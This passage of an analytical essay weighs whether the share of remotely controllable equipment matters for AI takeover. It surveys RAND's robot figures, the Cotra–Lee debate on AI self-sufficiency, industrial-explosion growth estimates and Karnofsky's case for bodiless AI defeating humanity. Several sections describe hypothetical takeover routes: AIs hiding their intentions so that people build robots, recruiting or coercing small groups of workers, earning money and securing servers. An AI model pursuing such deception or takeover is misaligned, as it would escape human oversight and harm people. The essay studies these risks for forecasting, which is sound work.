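| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 0.2% |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 0.03% |

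About one new robot in 3,100 was a humanoid, and most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work.

RAND's total also leaves out a lot of equipment that matters more than vacuum cleaners, including industrial robots and non-robotic equipment such as pumps, breakers and furnaces. Someone who could operate a city's water valves might do more harm than someone who controlled a million vacuum cleaners.

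A software update can turn a machine to hostile use only if someone hostile can send the update, the update can change how the machine moves, and the machine is physically able to do the harmful task. A count of robots measures none of these conditions. In the dispute over Yutong's buses in Oslo, for example, the parties agree that the maker can send updates but disagree about whether an update could stop a bus.

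Some of RAND's suggested rules would lower the remote share, and others would raise it. One would let robots receive software updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station, which would make them harder to reprogram from a distance. Others would require a wireless receiver that can shut a robot down safely, and an encrypted link through which authorised people can steer it away from danger. These would raise the stop and redirect shares but might still make robots safer. A higher share is therefore not necessarily more dangerous, because the danger depends on who can send the commands.

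### Could AI survive without people?

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the AI research organisation METR proposes as a milestone a population of AI systems that could survive and keep growing indefinitely without humans. This goes well beyond a high remote share, because the AI systems and their robots would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories they depend on, repair them, and build more. She considers reaching this milestone plausible within five to ten years.

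Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects it to take much longer. In a conversation published by the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, give these forecasts:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | No separate figure | Under 10% |
| Median estimate | Under 10 years | 50 years |
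| Never | No figure | 10% to 20% |

Lee and Cotra disagree first about robot bodies. Lee thinks current humanoids are far worse than people at handling objects, because human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Cotra thinks the bigger problem is that the robots have "bad brains", so better AI could make existing bodies much more useful. She accepts that the hardware might also be inadequate, and would like to know whether $100 million could buy a great robotic hand.

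Lee is at least as worried about repair. A prototype humanoid might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He compares humanoids to Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. They worked well when he saw them six years earlier, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. They still aren't, although the company has grown a lot since then.

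Robots' self-sufficiency depends heavily on how much work repairs take. Suppose a robot works for 150 hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes 15 hours of another robot's time, including making the parts. The robots would spend a tenth of their working time on repairs. If each repair took 150 hours, they would have no time left for anything else. Robots that break down every week could therefore sustain themselves if they were very easy to fix, but a business might still find them too expensive.

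Lee also expects people and robots to keep working together because specialised machines are cheaper than humanoids. A robot bolted to the floor might do 95% to 99% of a job while a person brings it parts and fixes it. The start share would then stay near zero, however much of the equipment was remotely operable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of the remaining tasks at around the same time, much as language models became able to write essays and code in the same period.

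### Thousands or millions of workers

AI might be able to manage with a small number of people before it can do without them. Cotra thinks millions of robots could plausibly sustain a large AI population with only thousands of human workers. An AI could direct those workers through cameras and earpieces, so they wouldn't need much expertise. Lee agrees that this could happen a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions.

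His main reason is that the work is spread over many places. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential and its robots can't do 1% of the work, somebody has to be in Chile to do it. People also cut timber, climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables, and they can't do all this from one location, however little work there is at each site.

Whether the answer is thousands or millions depends heavily on how long the sites can run without a visit. Suppose an AI population depends on 200,000 sites that employ 20 million people today:

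| What the sites need from people | Workers |
|---|---|
| All of today's work | 20 million |
| 1% of today's work, with nobody having to wait or travel | 200,000 |
| Someone on duty at every site at all times | About 840,000 |
| One day's visit a month | 10,000 |

The third row assumes a 40-hour week, so staffing each post around the clock takes 4.2 workers. The last row assumes that each worker can visit 20 sites a month. Even if robots did 99.9% of the work, the scenario in the third row would still take 840,000 people, because someone would always have to be at each site in case of a problem. Cotra's estimate of thousands of people is plausible if most sites can go weeks without help, and Lee's larger numbers are plausible if they can't.

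Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee didn't dispute this. She thinks it matters for takeover whether that number falls to 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI might need to coerce or recruit only a small group. The remote share doesn't determine this number, because economies with the same share could need very different numbers of people on site.

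Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the world's chip factories could take decades, because thousands of workers know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI to do these jobs, so it may already have the knowledge by then, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by experiment. The remote share doesn't help settle this, because it counts a machine that would respond to a command even if the sender wouldn't know which command to give.

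Cotra and Lee would both watch how quickly humanoid robots improve and how many of them companies make. Lee puts more weight on their cost and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would count progress in any kind of robot, and wants someone to map the steps that people still do in making chips and generating power. She also thinks superintelligent AI might skip ordinary robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such machines could take decades to develop.

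### Building new robots

Some researchers think today's equipment matters little because capable AI would direct people and machines to build something better. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the organisation Forethought, describe three stages:

1. AI directs human workers and makes them much more productive.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots.
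3. Very small machines build things even faster.

The first stage could happen with a remote share of zero, although it relies on people following an AI's instructions. Workers might wear cameras and microphones while the AI advises them and coordinates their work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could roughly double each worker's output, and that better organisation could triple it again. Another doubling could come from office workers moving into manual jobs, for a total increase of about tenfold.

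For the second stage, they compare what factories produce with the equipment used to produce it. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that output had consisted of new factories and machines, the capital would have taken about two years to double. They think AI could make the factories productive enough to cut this to a year or less. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

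Binder (2026) reaches a similar result in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using government tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another. He calculates that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. It could grow this fast by putting most of its output into new machines. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output, partly because there would be no workers to run extra factories.

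If these calculations are right, today's share affects when rapid growth starts more than how fast it eventually becomes. Suppose an automated sector doubles every year and gets no help from the rest of the economy. If it starts at 1% of today's output, it takes about 6.6 years to match today's economy. Starting at 10% would shorten that by about 3.3 years. A tenfold smaller starting share therefore causes a delay of a few years, and outside investment would shorten the delay.

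Binder argues that a few jobs robots can't do wouldn't prevent this growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This is a good argument about an economy in which people cooperate, but production would stop completely without people if everything the economy made required that task. An economy could therefore be growing explosively and still be far from self-sufficient.

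A note accompanying *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, makes the broader criticism that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is. For his calculation, Binder assumes that AI can do the cognitive work people do and could operate robots well enough to replace manual workers. The second assumption is one of the points on which Cotra and Lee disagree.

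### The first robots come from existing factories

The main reply to the industrial explosion argument is that existing factories have to make the first generation of machines. Binder accepts this. He writes that the factories and machines needed to automate production "do not yet exist" and expects total output to take several years to double the first time. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two to double again. Davidson and Hadshar also expect a transition in which owners switch existing equipment to making robots.

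Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly this could happen with human managers and workers. A new robot factory would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere, though converting an American car factory might take six to ten months. The world's current supply of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 figure. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

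Making 10 million humanoids a year would require factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's largest plants. Denain and Rivière estimate that building them would take about 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000, not counting suppliers. Capable robots could eventually replace many of these workers, but only after the first ones had been built.

The need for existing factories is a much bigger obstacle to a sudden takeover than to a gradual one. If an AI openly turned against people before there were many capable robots, it could lose the workers it needed to make more. But if people trusted the AI, or it hid its intentions, they would have strong commercial reasons to build the robots for it. A low remote share today would then give people time to notice a problem, but they might not notice it or act on it.

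### AI without bodies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they had no bodies and were no more intelligent than people. He assumes for the sake of argument that they want to do this and cooperate with one another. Assuming the first human-level system arrives around 2036, he estimates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That many copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

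AIs attempting a takeover could earn money, recruit human allies and operate robots remotely. They would also need somewhere safe to run, because people might try to switch off their servers. Karnofsky expects that companies will have put huge numbers of AIs to work throughout the economy by then, perhaps including some that control vehicles and weapons. If so, the relevant share is the one at that time, which could be much higher than today's.

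A low share doesn't refute his argument, because human allies could do the physical work that machines can't. But it makes the AIs depend more on those allies, and a plan that needs 100,000 helpers is harder to hide than one that needs a hundred. The AIs would also have to keep their servers powered and repaired after winning. They could use human labour for that if they controlled people instead of killing them, so they might be able to take over long before they could survive without people.

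### What a high or low share would change

| Argument | What it depends on most | If the share were high | If the share were low |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND on extinction | Control of specific systems, and running time without people | The AI might control what it needs, but might still depend on people for repairs | It would need more human help to reach those systems |
| RAND on robots | What the robots can do and who can update them | An attacker might also be able to disrupt equipment that isn't robotic | Robots could still do harm where they were common and capable |
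| Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI | How many people the sites still need | Self-sufficiency could still be decades away | Self-sufficiency would be further off, unless robots spread quickly |
| The industrial explosion | How quickly factories can make robots and more factories | Rapid growth might start a few years sooner | Rapid growth might start later but reach the same speed |
| Karnofsky on AI without bodies | The number of AIs and how much human help they can get | They would need fewer human allies | They would need more human allies, but could still win |
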